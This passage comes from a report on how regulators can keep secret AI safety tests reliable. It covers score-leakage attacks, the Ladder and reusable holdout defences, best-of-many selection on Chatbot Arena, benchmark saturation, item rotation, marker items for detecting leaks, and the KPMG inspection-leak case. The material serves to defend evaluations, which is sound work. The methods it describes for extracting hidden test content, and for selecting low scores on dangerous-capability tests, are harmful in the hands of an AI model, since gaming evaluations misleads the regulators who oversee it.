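Rounding the scores to whole percentages would hardly weaken the attack, because it needs them only to within about 1/√*n*, here about three points. An enclave that returns only the total score would not stop it either. A developer could submit programs that answer yes or no by applying an arbitrary fixed rule to the text of each question, which has the same effect as a random answer sheet. The developer could then combine the rules by majority vote without ever seeing a question. To stop this, the evaluator would have to notice the strange code or refuse to run so many submissions.

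Yes/no items are the easiest to attack. A random answer to an open-ended question is almost never right, so guessing gives the attacker no useful information. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that reusing a test set causes less overfitting when items have many possible answers.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt propose giving out fewer scores. Their algorithm, the Ladder, records each participant's best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a set margin, the participant receives the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the participant sees the old best score again and learns only that there was no clear improvement. In the attack above, the attacker would receive no new score for most of the random sheets.

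The Ladder guarantees that the best recorded score stays close to the truth, however the participant chooses submissions. The error is at most of the order of (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). Because *k* appears only inside a logarithm, a hundred times as many submissions increase the error only slightly. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can push the worst-case error below the order of √(ln *k* / *n*).

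In an experiment with 4,000 hidden labels, their attack badly distorted scores on a conventional leaderboard but changed those on the Ladder no more than chance would explain. They then reran 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard, so participants in an honest contest would have lost little by its use.

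The Ladder's theoretical guarantee is too weak to be useful for tests of the size regulators use. With 1,000 items and 100 submissions, the expression above is about 0.23 even without its constant, and an error of 23 points is more than twice what the random-sheet attack gains. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting of the Ladder when the sample is small. The simplest version also assumes that each participant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A company that submitted models through partners or subsidiaries would have the same advantage as a participant with several accounts.

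Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) describe another approach, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The participant works freely on a practice set drawn from the same source as the hidden set. To check a result, it uses an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares the model's scores on the two sets. If the scores are about equal, the participant learns only that they agree. If they differ, the participant has overfitted the practice items, and Thresholdout returns the hidden-set score with random noise added.

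The number of queries Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with *n*, provided that the number of times the participant overfits grows no faster than *n*². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes this limit on overfitting when it proposes an alternative. The practice set is a bigger problem for a regulator. MLCommons already publishes half of the AILuminate prompts, so it could run such a scheme, but an authority cannot hand out half of its questions on pathogens. A developer facing a sanction might also object to a score that contains deliberate noise.

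Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler algorithm, SparseValidate, whose idea suits a regulator better. It answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model's accuracy reaches a certain level. If nearly all the answers are the same, the participant learns very little.

If an authority reports only "pass" or "fail" and stops testing after the first pass, every reply before the last is a "fail". The developer could therefore have written down all its submissions in advance, so the bound for fixed submissions, which grows slowly with the number of attempts, applies again. On 1,000 items, allowing 100 attempts instead of one widens the margin of error from 4.3 to 6.4 points, and the authority can add the difference to its pass mark. But a developer that fails doesn't learn how far it fell short.

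### How much overfitting researchers have found

In practice, adaptive reuse has done much less harm than the worst case allows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images on which researchers had tuned their models for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was lower on the new test sets than on the originals, by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10.

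Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to the new images being slightly harder, rather than to years of overfitting. They split the drop into an adaptivity gap, from tuning models to the old test; a distribution gap, from differences between the old and new images; and a generalisation gap, from chance. Chance could explain only about one percentage point on ImageNet, where the new set had 10,000 images. The newest models came after the most tuning, so if adaptivity explained the rest, they should have lost the most. But the ranking of models hardly changed, and models that did better on the old test tended to lose less. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. When the researchers kept only the easiest new images, the old ImageNet accuracies returned almost exactly.

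Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison because it usually splits each test set at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, while the private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores across 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little sign of adaptive overfitting. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically less than one point of accuracy. Most exceptions had a non-random split or a very small test set, one with 209 items in its public part. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable.

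Blum and Hardt suggest that such results arise because people who keep a change only if it clearly beats their previous best are unknowingly following the Ladder's rule. But the protection is incomplete. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, which studied automatic searches for the best training settings, found some overfitting of this kind in about 40% of runs.

These findings apply only partly to regulators' tests of language models. Kaggle contestants had little reason to exploit the public score, because they knew a second set of labels would decide the prize. A developer facing a single secret test has no such reason for restraint. Regulators' tests are also often small, like those in the Kaggle exceptions. And a language-model developer can commission new training data on any subject where its model scores badly, while Kaggle competitions centre on a training set that the organisers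 supply. But regulators give far fewer scores. The AI Security Institute tested some 30 models from several companies in two years, while a popular Kaggle contest processes thousands of submissions.

The closest evidence for language models comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It has no fixed test set, because users keep writing new prompts, but it shows how companies use repeated private tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let some companies test many versions in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

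To measure how much luck this adds, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had an uncertainty of about 20 points, so chance can easily explain the difference. But a company that can hide the lower score still gets the higher rank. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The gain from submitting many versions is less certain. Singh and colleagues put it at about 50 points for 20 simulated versions in their main text, but at about 100 points for 10 in their summary. Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

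They also tested what a developer gains from knowing the kind of question users ask. They trained one model without Arena data and another on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, then tested both on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar prompts. The model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons and the other won 49.9%, though the Arena data had limited benefit on other tasks. A developer that has logged a regulator's questions could gain in the same way by training on similar questions, without using the logged ones.

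Selecting the best version would distort a secret test too. If a model solves half of a 500-item test, its score has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If a developer submitted 27 equally good versions and their errors were independent, the best would score about 4.5 points too high. The real gain would be smaller, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same items. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer would pick the lowest score instead. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every result and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. A regulator could at least record every run and apply the same limit to each company.

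### Tests that models outgrow

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, shows how quickly models can reach the top of a test even when most of its content is hidden. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score at the tier's launch in July 2025 at about 5%, on 50 problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

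Scores rose faster still on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Humans can solve all of its environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private set when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI designed for managing long tasks. The test either lost its value in less than six months or is still useful, depending on which software the evaluator accepts.

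Neither case separates real improvement from the other two causes. The developers' servers had received the semi-private ARC items, and OpenAI had previously had access to FrontierMath problems. Still, secrecy clearly did not keep either test difficult for long.

A test can tell models apart only while their scores are not close to 0% or 100%. On 500 items, a model that solves 98% makes 10 mistakes and one that solves 99% makes 5. The second model fails half as often, but a gap of five mistakes could easily be chance. Very low scores cause the same problem. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the leading models all scored below 1%, so it could not rank them.

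A regulator can use a test for longer to check models against a fixed threshold than to rank them. For example, if human experts average 48% on a chemistry test, the regulator can still use it to check whether a model matches them when models score 90%. But once every new model passes, the test only confirms what the regulator already expects, and it can't show how far models have surpassed the experts.

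Saturation also affects unused items. A reserve set written in 2025 gets easier for new models at the same rate as the items in service. A custodian therefore gains little by saving difficult items for years. Reserve items stay useful longer as a check for leaks, because that check works as long as they match the exposed items in difficulty and models do not yet solve nearly all of both.

### How long a regulator can expect a set to last

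It is cautious to assume that a test item lasts only one model generation after exposure. Once a developer's server has received an item in readable form, the item remains sound for models that have already finished training, but it may not be for the company's next model. Most items will probably last longer, because contracts forbid training on them and a few copies may have little effect. However, Schaeffer and colleagues tested models only up to 344 million parameters, and none of the studies above measured how often logged test items end up in training data. Items that an evaluator runs only on its own hardware, or in an enclave that works as intended, do not lose value in this way.

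Score leakage depends on the number of submissions, not on time. Rearranging the formula for the random-sheet attack shows how many exact scores a dishonest developer needs to gain a margin *ε*:

*k* ≈ π²*ε*²*n*.

A dishonest developer needs about 25 scores to gain five points on a test of 1,000 yes/no items, and about 12 on a test of 500. The Kaggle results suggest that honest developers could receive many more scores and gain less than a point. An evaluator cannot easily tell which kind it faces, so it should plan for the lower number of scores when a result has serious consequences. Tests with open-ended answers can probably be reused more, but how much more is uncertain, because none of these studies measured what a language-model developer gains from repeated scores on a fixed secret set.

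FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a test meant to rank the strongest models has a useful life of roughly six to 14 months before it saturates. Two mathematical and puzzle-like benchmarks are weak evidence of how long a biology or cyber test would last, since progress in those fields may be slower or faster. Writing the items, checking them and obtaining security clearances also uses up part of that period. A regulator that spends a year preparing a very hard test could find on the first run that the leading models already solve most of it.

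## One-time use, rotation and retirement of test items

If a test item may last only one model generation after a developer's server has received it, the custodian has to plan how to use its stock. It can use each item once, or reuse items and limit how many of them any one company has received. *Rotation* means replacing or redrawing the items in use, on a schedule or after a set number of uses. *Retirement* means permanently withdrawing an item from scoring. Exam boards have done both for decades, but some of their methods work less well when a company's server can store every question.

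### Using each item once

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), candidates could then take the paper GRE four times a year, and each sitting had different questions. Anyone who memorised questions therefore could not help a friend at the next sitting.

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose a similar exam for language models, modelled on the school olympiads in mathematics and other subjects. It would run as follows:

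1. Experts submit tasks, and a small committee selects and edits them. The simplest rule is that task writers may not enter a model in the same round.
2. The committee publishes the rules, such as length limits and permitted tools, but keeps the tasks and even the types of task secret. It also publishes a hash of the encrypted test file, so that outsiders can later check that nobody changed it.
3. Developers freeze their models.
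4. The organisers run all the models with the same software.
5. They publish the scores, followed by the tasks and the scoring code.

The developer of a closed model still receives the questions in step 4, but by then it can't train that model on them. Later leaks do no harm, because the organisers publish the tasks themselves. Each developer also submits a single version, so it can't enter many versions and report the best score, as companies did on Chatbot Arena.

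Cruz and Aji have not yet run such an exam, and they acknowledge several weaknesses. A developer could change the model behind its interface during the exam or pass the questions to another system, and the organisers could not detect this. They would therefore report closed models separately from open-weight ones, which they can run themselves. A small set of tasks may also happen to suit one model. If the organisers find a fault in their software, they would have to rerun every model on questions that the developers' servers have already received, and the freeze would have to last until the rerun was over.

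A regulator would struggle to test all companies with one exam at the same time, because they finish their models at different times. If each model needed 250 new items, the roughly 30 models that the AI Security Institute tested in about two years would have required 7,500. The institute also could not publish its biology questions afterwards. For tasks that might help attackers, Cruz and Aji suggest delaying publication or removing the dangerous parts.

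Prizes give a rough idea of what a test item costs. Humanity's Last Exam offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. At $500 each, 7,500 items would cost $3.75 million before anyone had checked them. Agentic tasks cost more. A human expert needs 20 hours for a single trial run of "The Last Ones", on top of the time needed to build the network.

Exam boards often rely on volunteers. NCSBN (2011), the council of state regulators behind the American nursing licence exam, reports that more than 141 nurses joined its writing panels in the 2010 financial year. Each panel lasts four days, so the nurses gave over 560 days of work if each attended once. Other nurses then reviewed every question. A regulator that needs virologists with security clearance to write its questions can't count on that many volunteers.

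### Drawing from a pool

It is cheaper to write a large pool of items and draw some at random for each test. If the pool has *N* items and each test uses *m*, a given item stays out of one test with probability 1 − *m*/*N*, and out of *T* separate draws with probability (1 − *m*/*N*)^*T*. On average, *T* tests therefore expose this share of the pool:

1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*T*.

Any two tests have *m*²/*N* items in common on average. With 5,000 items and 250 per test, that is 12.5.

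| Tests so far | Share of the pool exposed | Exposed items expected in the next test of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12.5 |
| 5 | 23% | 57 |
| 10 | 40% | 100 |
| 20 | 64% | 160 |
| 40 | 87% | 218 |

Suppose one company has received five of these tests and trains its next model on all of them. If the model memorises every answer and can solve half of the items it hasn't seen, it will score about 61% on the sixth test instead of 50%.

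Enlarging the pool is an expensive remedy. To keep exposure below 10% after 20 tests, the custodian would need almost 48,000 items, which would cost about $24 million at $500 each.

Keeping good records is much cheaper. A custodian that knows which items each company has received can leave them out of that company's next draw. A pool of 5,000 items then lasts for 20 tests of each company without repeats, and different companies can receive the same items. The nursing exam has a similar rule, under which nobody who retakes it gets a question they have seen in the past year. The rule for AI companies would have to be permanent, because a company can keep its log of the test items indefinitely. The rule fails if one company gets another's log.

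The custodian should keep part of the pool out of the draw as a reserve set. If it reserves 1,000 of the 5,000 items, tests expose the remaining 4,000 faster, reaching about 72% of them after 20 tests. Checking a closed model through an API with reserve items uses them up, so at 250 items per check the reserve would last for four checks. Items that a custodian runs only inside an enclave, as in the AILuminate pilot, could in principle be reused.

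### How Kaplan's staff memorised the computerised GRE

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) introduced a computerised GRE in 1993. It offered the exam almost every day and could not replace all the questions each time. Kaplan, a company that prepares students for tests, heard from clients that lists of questions were circulating. In late 1994 it sent 20 employees to take the exam once each and remember what they could. Within weeks, by Kaplan's account, they had collected 70% to 80% of the questions. ETS stopped the computerised exam for the last week of December and promised to show each question to a smaller share of candidates. It also sued Kaplan for breach of copyright.

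The accounts differ on the numbers. Viadero (1998), in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*, counts 22 test-takers. In The Dartmouth's *Computerized GRE halted* (1995), a Kaplan manager puts the pool at 600 questions before the complaint and 1,000 afterwards. But FairTest, in *ETS and Test Cheating*, says that Kaplan showed ETS parts of 200 questions, a third of 600. Perhaps ETS was using only part of the pool at the time.

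The pool formula makes Kaplan's claim plausible. Twenty people who each bring back a random 40 of 600 questions will together have about 75% of them. They would have 56% of a pool of 1,000 questions, and less than 8% of the 10,000 that Kaplan wanted.

However, the computerised GRE was an adaptive test, which gives harder questions to a candidate who answers correctly, rather than drawing questions at random. Candidates of similar ability got many of the same questions, although ETS had argued that everyone would get a different exam and so people could not pass on useful questions. According to FairTest, the president of ETS later admitted under oath that one or two people with good memories could have given the next candidate a substantial advantage. That advantage depends more on how much of their own exam the candidate has already seen than on how much of the whole question pool is known.

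Everyone involved had an interest in the outcome. ETS pointed out that coaching companies earn more from a few large paper exams a year, and FairTest is an advocacy group that campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests. But the judge found that some questions had reappeared often enough to make cheating possible. Kaplan settled in January 1998, paying $150,000 and agreeing not to memorise ETS questions again. ETS may have had less reason to be surprised than it seemed. FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* quotes two ETS researchers who wrote before the launch that they feared groups would memorise parts of the pool and combine them.

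### Limiting how often an item appears

Adaptive tests overuse their best questions because the software selects whichever item gives the most information about a candidate. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) warns that every candidate can then receive the same small set of items, which they can memorise and share. Test designers call the remedies *exposure control*. *Computerized adaptive testing* (2010) divides them into methods that choose at random among several suitable items and methods that limit how often each item is used.

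The best-known limit comes from a paper that Sympson and Hetter gave at a military testing conference in 1985. When the software selects an item, it runs a small lottery before showing it. The item's chance of appearing is

P(shown) = P(selected) × P(shown | selected).

The test designer sets the last factor. If the software would select an item for 60% of candidates and the designer wants at most 20% to see it, the software should show the item with a probability of one in three each time it is selected. Otherwise, the software tries another item.

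The limit holds only approximately. *S2A3* (2026) simulated 100,000 sittings with a limit of 1%, and the most frequent items appeared in 1.09% to 1.24% of them. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) notes that the method may also do little to bring rarely used items into use, which would leave the custodian paying for many items it seldom uses.

A measure called the test overlap rate reveals this waste. *Application and Simulation of Computerized Adaptive Tests Through the Package catsim* (2017) describes it as the average share of items that two candidates have in common. If *S*² is the variance of the items' exposure rates, the overlap rate is

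*m*/*N* + (*N*/*m*)*S*².

When all items appear equally often, *S*² is zero and the overlap is at its minimum, which is 5% for a test of 250 items drawn from a pool of 5,000. If the software uses only 1,000 of the 5,000 items, the overlap rises to 25%.

*Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2011) uses a simpler method, in which a new, smaller pool is drawn from the full one before each exam, with a fixed share from each subject. If each item may be shown to at most a proportion *π* of candidates, the full pool must be at least 1/*π* times the size of the smaller one. A limit of 5% therefore requires a full pool at least 20 times as large.

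These limits protect tests of AI less well than tests of people. In the *S2A3* simulation, a limit of 1% still lets about 1,000 candidates see an item. That does little harm if each remembers a few questions, but an AI company that has received an item once can keep it indefinitely. A regulator would gain more by limiting how many companies receive each item. It could give each company its own part of the pool, so that a leak from one does not spoil the others' tests. The companies would then take different tests, which would make their scores harder to compare.

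AI testers with a fixed pass threshold could usefully borrow the nursing exam's rule for stopping early. NCSBN's *NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026) gives a range of 85 to 150 questions per candidate. The exam ends as soon as the computer can determine with 95% certainty whether the candidate is above or below the passing standard. If an AI test has 250 items and a threshold of 60%, and a model has solved 45 of the first 50, the result is fairly clear and the evaluator need not expose the other 200. The evaluator would have to set a stricter standard of certainty than usual, because checking after every answer increases the risk that a lucky or unlucky run produces the wrong result.

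### Recent questions and templates

Some public benchmarks avoid contamination by using questions newer than a model's training data. *LiveBench* (2024) describes a set of about 1,000 questions based on recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets. The organisers replace about a sixth of them each month, so the whole set changes roughly every six months. LiveCodeBench records the publication date of each programming contest problem, so an evaluator can count only those newer than a model's training data.

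This method needs no secrecy, and competitions and journals supply much of the raw material. It does need steady work. To save computing, LiveBench's organisers keep only about two versions of each model family on the leaderboard. The method's weakness is that the questions soon stop being new. If a set turns over in six months, a model whose training data ended two months ago could already have seen about two-thirds of it. The evaluator also has to trust the developer's account of when the data ended, and a recent competition problem may closely resemble an old one.

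A regulator could build cyber tests from recently published software flaws, since researchers keep publishing new ones, provided the model can't look up the fix. Recent material is less suitable for tests of dangerous biology, because the custodian would not want to wait for someone to publish new hazardous research.

A *template* is a pattern from which software generates many versions of an item. It could give a hacking challenge new passwords, network addresses and flags for each run, or give a chemistry problem new quantities. Templates protect well against memorised answers, which no longer helped Schaeffer and colleagues' small models once the numbers changed. Most of the work comes at the start, because the writer has to produce a program that works out the correct answer for every version and check that the versions are equally hard.

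However, a developer that logs several versions of an item can work out the template and generate as much practice material as it likes. The custodian should therefore measure the size of a pool by counting templates rather than versions. If a pool of 5,000 items comes from 100 templates, with 50 versions of each, a single test of 250 items exposes about 92 of the templates.

### China's question banks

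In China, companies write and keep the test questions themselves. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. This became the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) explains that providers must meet it as part of the filing they make before opening a service to the public.

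An appendix sets out how to test a model. It is labelled "for reference", but it gives exact numbers:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum random draw | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for harmful or unlawful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of replies acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

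The content bank must cover 31 kinds of risk, from incitement to subvert the state to breaches of privacy. The last bank, which includes questions on Chinese history, culture and beliefs, stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Companies must update each bank at least once a month, but the appendix sets no minimum number of new questions.

These banks can't serve as a secret test because the company that builds the model holds the questions. Two draws of 1,000 from the smallest permitted content bank share 500 questions on average. Another part of the standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. If a company uses the same questions for both, a good result may show only that the model learned them. The method is still a sensible form of quality control, but a regulator needs other questions for its own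 checks.

The Financial Times reported in 2024 on tests by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, in which officials question AI models directly. Several other outlets summarised the report. Davies (2024) writes in *Communist AI?* that the regulator would review large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba as well as start-ups. According to NBC Chicago, local officials put the questions to the models, many of them about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, and also review training data and safety procedures. An employee of a Hangzhou company said that the tests took months and involved trial and error, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. These accounts all rely on one newspaper's sources and leave open how many questions officials ask, who writes them and how often they change.

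If companies do pass by trial and error, they are learning from repeated results, and this adaptive reuse spoils a fixed test. The number of tests adds to the problem. Companies had filed 346 services by the end of March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). If officials had drawn 200 questions from a pool of 5,000 for each service, they would have used nearly every question in the pool.

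The companies' questions and the official ones may be linked in other ways. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) cites a set of test questions for AI services released in 2024 by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which both helped draft the standard. This set is not necessarily the regulator's own test. Scholars also disagree about what a company risks by failing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes one who sees the filing as mere registration and another who says officials began to treat it more like a licence.

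### How a custodian notices a leak

A custodian can detect leaks by planting *marker items*, which contain an invented detail that appears nowhere else, such as a fictional firm's random eight-digit registration number. Later, it gives a new model the text up to the number and asks it to complete the number. A model that has never been exposed to the item would guess correctly about once in 100 million attempts. If each company received a different number, the answer also shows whose copy leaked.

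The invented detail must be in the part that might leak. A detail in the question can expose a leak from a company's server, while one only in the answer key would point to the custodian's own files. Marker items should not count towards the score, since nobody can answer a question about an invented fact from knowledge.

Failing to complete the number proves little, because the model could have trained on a few copies of the item without learning the number. A dishonest developer could also remove anything that looks like a marker.

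Custodians can also find leaks by searching the internet. The nursing council hires two security firms to look for its questions online and stops using any that its experts consider compromised. An AI custodian should search only for short fragments of its questions, because typing a whole question into a search engine reveals it to the company that runs the engine.

The custodian can also look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on exposed items with its scores on reserve items from the same pool. With 250 items in each set and a model that solves about half, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly nine points. A model would need to have memorised about 18% of the exposed items to produce the same gap. With 1,000 items in each set, chance gaps are smaller, and memorising about 9% would match them. On tests of dangerous capabilities, the custodian should also look for unusually low scores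 on the exposed items.

This comparison does not detect whether a developer trained its model on the topics of the logged questions, because that training would improve the model equally on old and new items from the same pool.

Testing each item separately for suspicious changes produces many false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, about 25 of 500 items that had not leaked would look suspicious by chance. Comparing groups of items that went to the same company at the same time works better and also helps to locate the leak.

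### When to retire an item

A regulator should fix its rules for retirement before it sees any results. Otherwise it could drop the items that a disliked company answered well and call them compromised. The evidence on leaks and ageing supports rules along these lines:

| Event | What the custodian withdraws |
|---|---|
| Someone finds an item online, or a model completes a marker | The item and everything exposed with it, for all companies |
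| A company that has received an item in readable form trains a new model | That item, for that company's later models |
| Exposed and reserve items give clearly different scores | The exposed group, after which the custodian repeats the test with reserve items |
| Nearly all new models solve an item | The item, if the test is meant to rank models |
| Experts find an error or outdated content | The item, and the custodian rescores earlier results |

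The rule for new models uses up the most test items. A regulator with few items might reuse them in lower-stakes tests and save unused ones for decisions that could delay a release. It might also relax the rule for a company whose storage terms it has verified.

Few people read a secret test, so outdated content is easy to overlook. The nursing council has experts review every question in its bank at least once every four years. Cyber tasks would need much more frequent reviews, since a software update can make a realistic attack obsolete within weeks.

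Hazardous items need secure storage or destruction after retirement. The custodian can publish other retired items, but it should first check that they don't share a template with items still in use.

### Comparing scores from different items

Rotation makes scores harder to compare. If a model solves half of a large pool, its scores on two separate draws of 250 items will often differ by four or five points by chance. Two equally good models could easily fall on opposite sides of a threshold if they are tested on different draws, whereas giving both the same items ensures that neither gets an easier set than the other.

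New items can also be consistently harder than the old ones, as the images in Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet set were, and this could cause an unchanged model to fail a test it had previously passed. A test's content can change too. LiveBench began with six categories and *Position* (2026) analysed seven, so an overall score from 2024 does not measure quite the same thing as a recent one.

Exam boards measure how hard each question is before they count it towards a score. The nursing council adds unscored new questions to real exams and waits until at least 400 suitable candidates have answered each one. AI testers can't copy this directly, because there aren't 400 independent frontier models, and sending a new question to companies for a trial would expose it.

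Another common method is to put some of the same questions in both tests and use them to adjust the scores. These shared questions, called anchors, have to stay in use for a long time, so they are the most likely to leak. If a new model has memorised them, it will look more able than it is, and its weaker results on the new questions will make them look harder than they are. The adjustment would then raise its score on the rest of the test too.

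A safer way is to run a fixed group of open-weight models on both tests, which exposes nothing. If the group averages 40% on the old items and 36% on the new ones, the new test is probably about four points harder for models of that kind. But the gap may be different for a frontier model, so the regulator should treat scores close to the threshold as undecided and retest those models on more items.

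## Leaks by staff, contractors and people who change employers

Rotation limits what a developer's servers can collect. But the people who write, check and run a secret test also know its content, and some later work for the companies they tested. In the best-documented leak of this kind, the auditing firm KPMG obtained its regulator's secret inspection lists three years in a row.

### How content leaves with people

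In the simplest kind of leak, an employee deliberately sends a test file to a developer or reads from it over the phone, perhaps out of anger or to impress a future employer. A developer can also hire someone for what they know about the test. It doesn't have to ask for the test, because a new employee who wants to be useful may volunteer what the evaluator looks for.

Remembered knowledge is harder to police because nobody copies anything. Someone who has spent two years writing virology questions for a government will remember which techniques the test covers, how the rubric gives partial credit and where models usually fail. If they then join a developer, they might steer the training data towards those topics because they sincerely believe those topics matter. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to use their old employer's secrets but not their own skill, and for an experienced test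 writer the two overlap.

### KPMG and its inspectors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects some of each American audit firm's audits and keeps its selection secret until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected (46%), up from 34% the year before. The main account of what followed is *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order whose facts KPMG admitted.

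KPMG recruited Brian Sweet, one of the PCAOB inspectors who reviewed its audits, to improve its inspection results. When he left the PCAOB in April 2015, he took a hard drive of confidential files. They included the list of KPMG audits to be inspected that year, what the inspectors would focus on in each, and the criteria for choosing them. On his first day at KPMG, his new colleagues asked him about the inspections over lunch. Sweet later testified that David Middendorf, a senior partner, told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from.

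Within days Thomas Whittle, the partner who oversaw inspections, had the list. KPMG had already locked the files of most of the audits on it, and apparently nobody changed them. But Whittle told Sweet to explain to some partners why the PCAOB had picked their audits, so they could prepare better answers. KPMG also passed the selection criteria to a consultant it had hired to predict which audits the PCAOB would pick the next year.

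Cynthia Holder, a friend of Sweet's who led inspections at the PCAOB, hoped to follow him to KPMG. In May 2015 she sent him a confidential document he had asked for. About two weeks later she told the PCAOB's ethics staff that she had recused herself from work on KPMG, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Cynthia Holder, CPA* (2018), which sets out allegations against her and four others. In June she told Sweet that the PCAOB had cancelled a planned inspection. KPMG hired her that summer.

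The next leak came from Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB. In March 2016 he learned that he had not been promoted. The SEC alleged that he then opened the new KPMG list in an internal database, although he had moved to inspecting a different firm. He phoned Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients (the 2018 document says 12).

KPMG had already signed off these audits, but it had 45 days to assemble the final files. Sweet and others reviewed the papers for seven of the banks and suggested revisions. To hide the purpose, another partner told colleagues that the reviews were routine and covered all 35 banks in a monitoring programme. KPMG's inspection results that year contained no criticism of its audits of banks' general allowance for loan losses, an area where it had often done badly. After discovering the leak, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks to replace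 those KPMG had known about, and found deficiencies in the auditing of loan-loss allowances at six of them.

The replacement inspections served the same purpose as testing a model on reserve items. The contrast suggests that the leak had hidden real faults, although ten banks are a small sample and the PCAOB does not choose audits at random. Going Concern, a trade blog, puts KPMG's eventual deficiency rate for 2016 at 43%, higher than the year before. Thirteen names were enough to distort the result. Someone could pass on a list that short in one phone call, and could do the same with the list of topics that an AI evaluator had drawn from its pool.

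In early 2017 Wada, who was now applying for a job at KPMG, passed on a preliminary list and then a list of 47 audits. The audits were still under way, so KPMG could have improved them before inspectors arrived. But the way Sweet warned one partner about a coming inspection made her suspect a leak. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB. The scheme had lasted almost two years, and in the SEC's account this partner's suspicion exposed it, rather than any check at the PCAOB. The SEC alleged that Sweet and Holder then agreed to tell investigators that the list had come in the post from an unknown sender.

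KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for illicit use of PCAOB data and for a separate scandal in which its auditors shared answers to internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The firm had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics and integrity controls. The PCAOB fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved (PCAOB, 2022).

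### How the convictions fell

In March 2019 a jury acquitted Middendorf and Wada of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months. Both remained free on bail while they appealed.

The wire fraud statute required prosecutors to show that the scheme aimed to obtain "property". In December 2022 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled in another case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that a health agency's confidential plans for new regulations were not property. Prosecutors conceded in a July 2023 filing with that court that they could not distinguish the PCAOB's lists from those plans. The lists had taken time and money to make, but they were valuable only for regulating.

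The court sent the case back for dismissal that December (King & Spalding, *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader*, 2023). The people who had pleaded guilty also had their convictions overturned. Holder had already served her eight-month prison sentence by then (Bloomberg Government, *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*, 2024).

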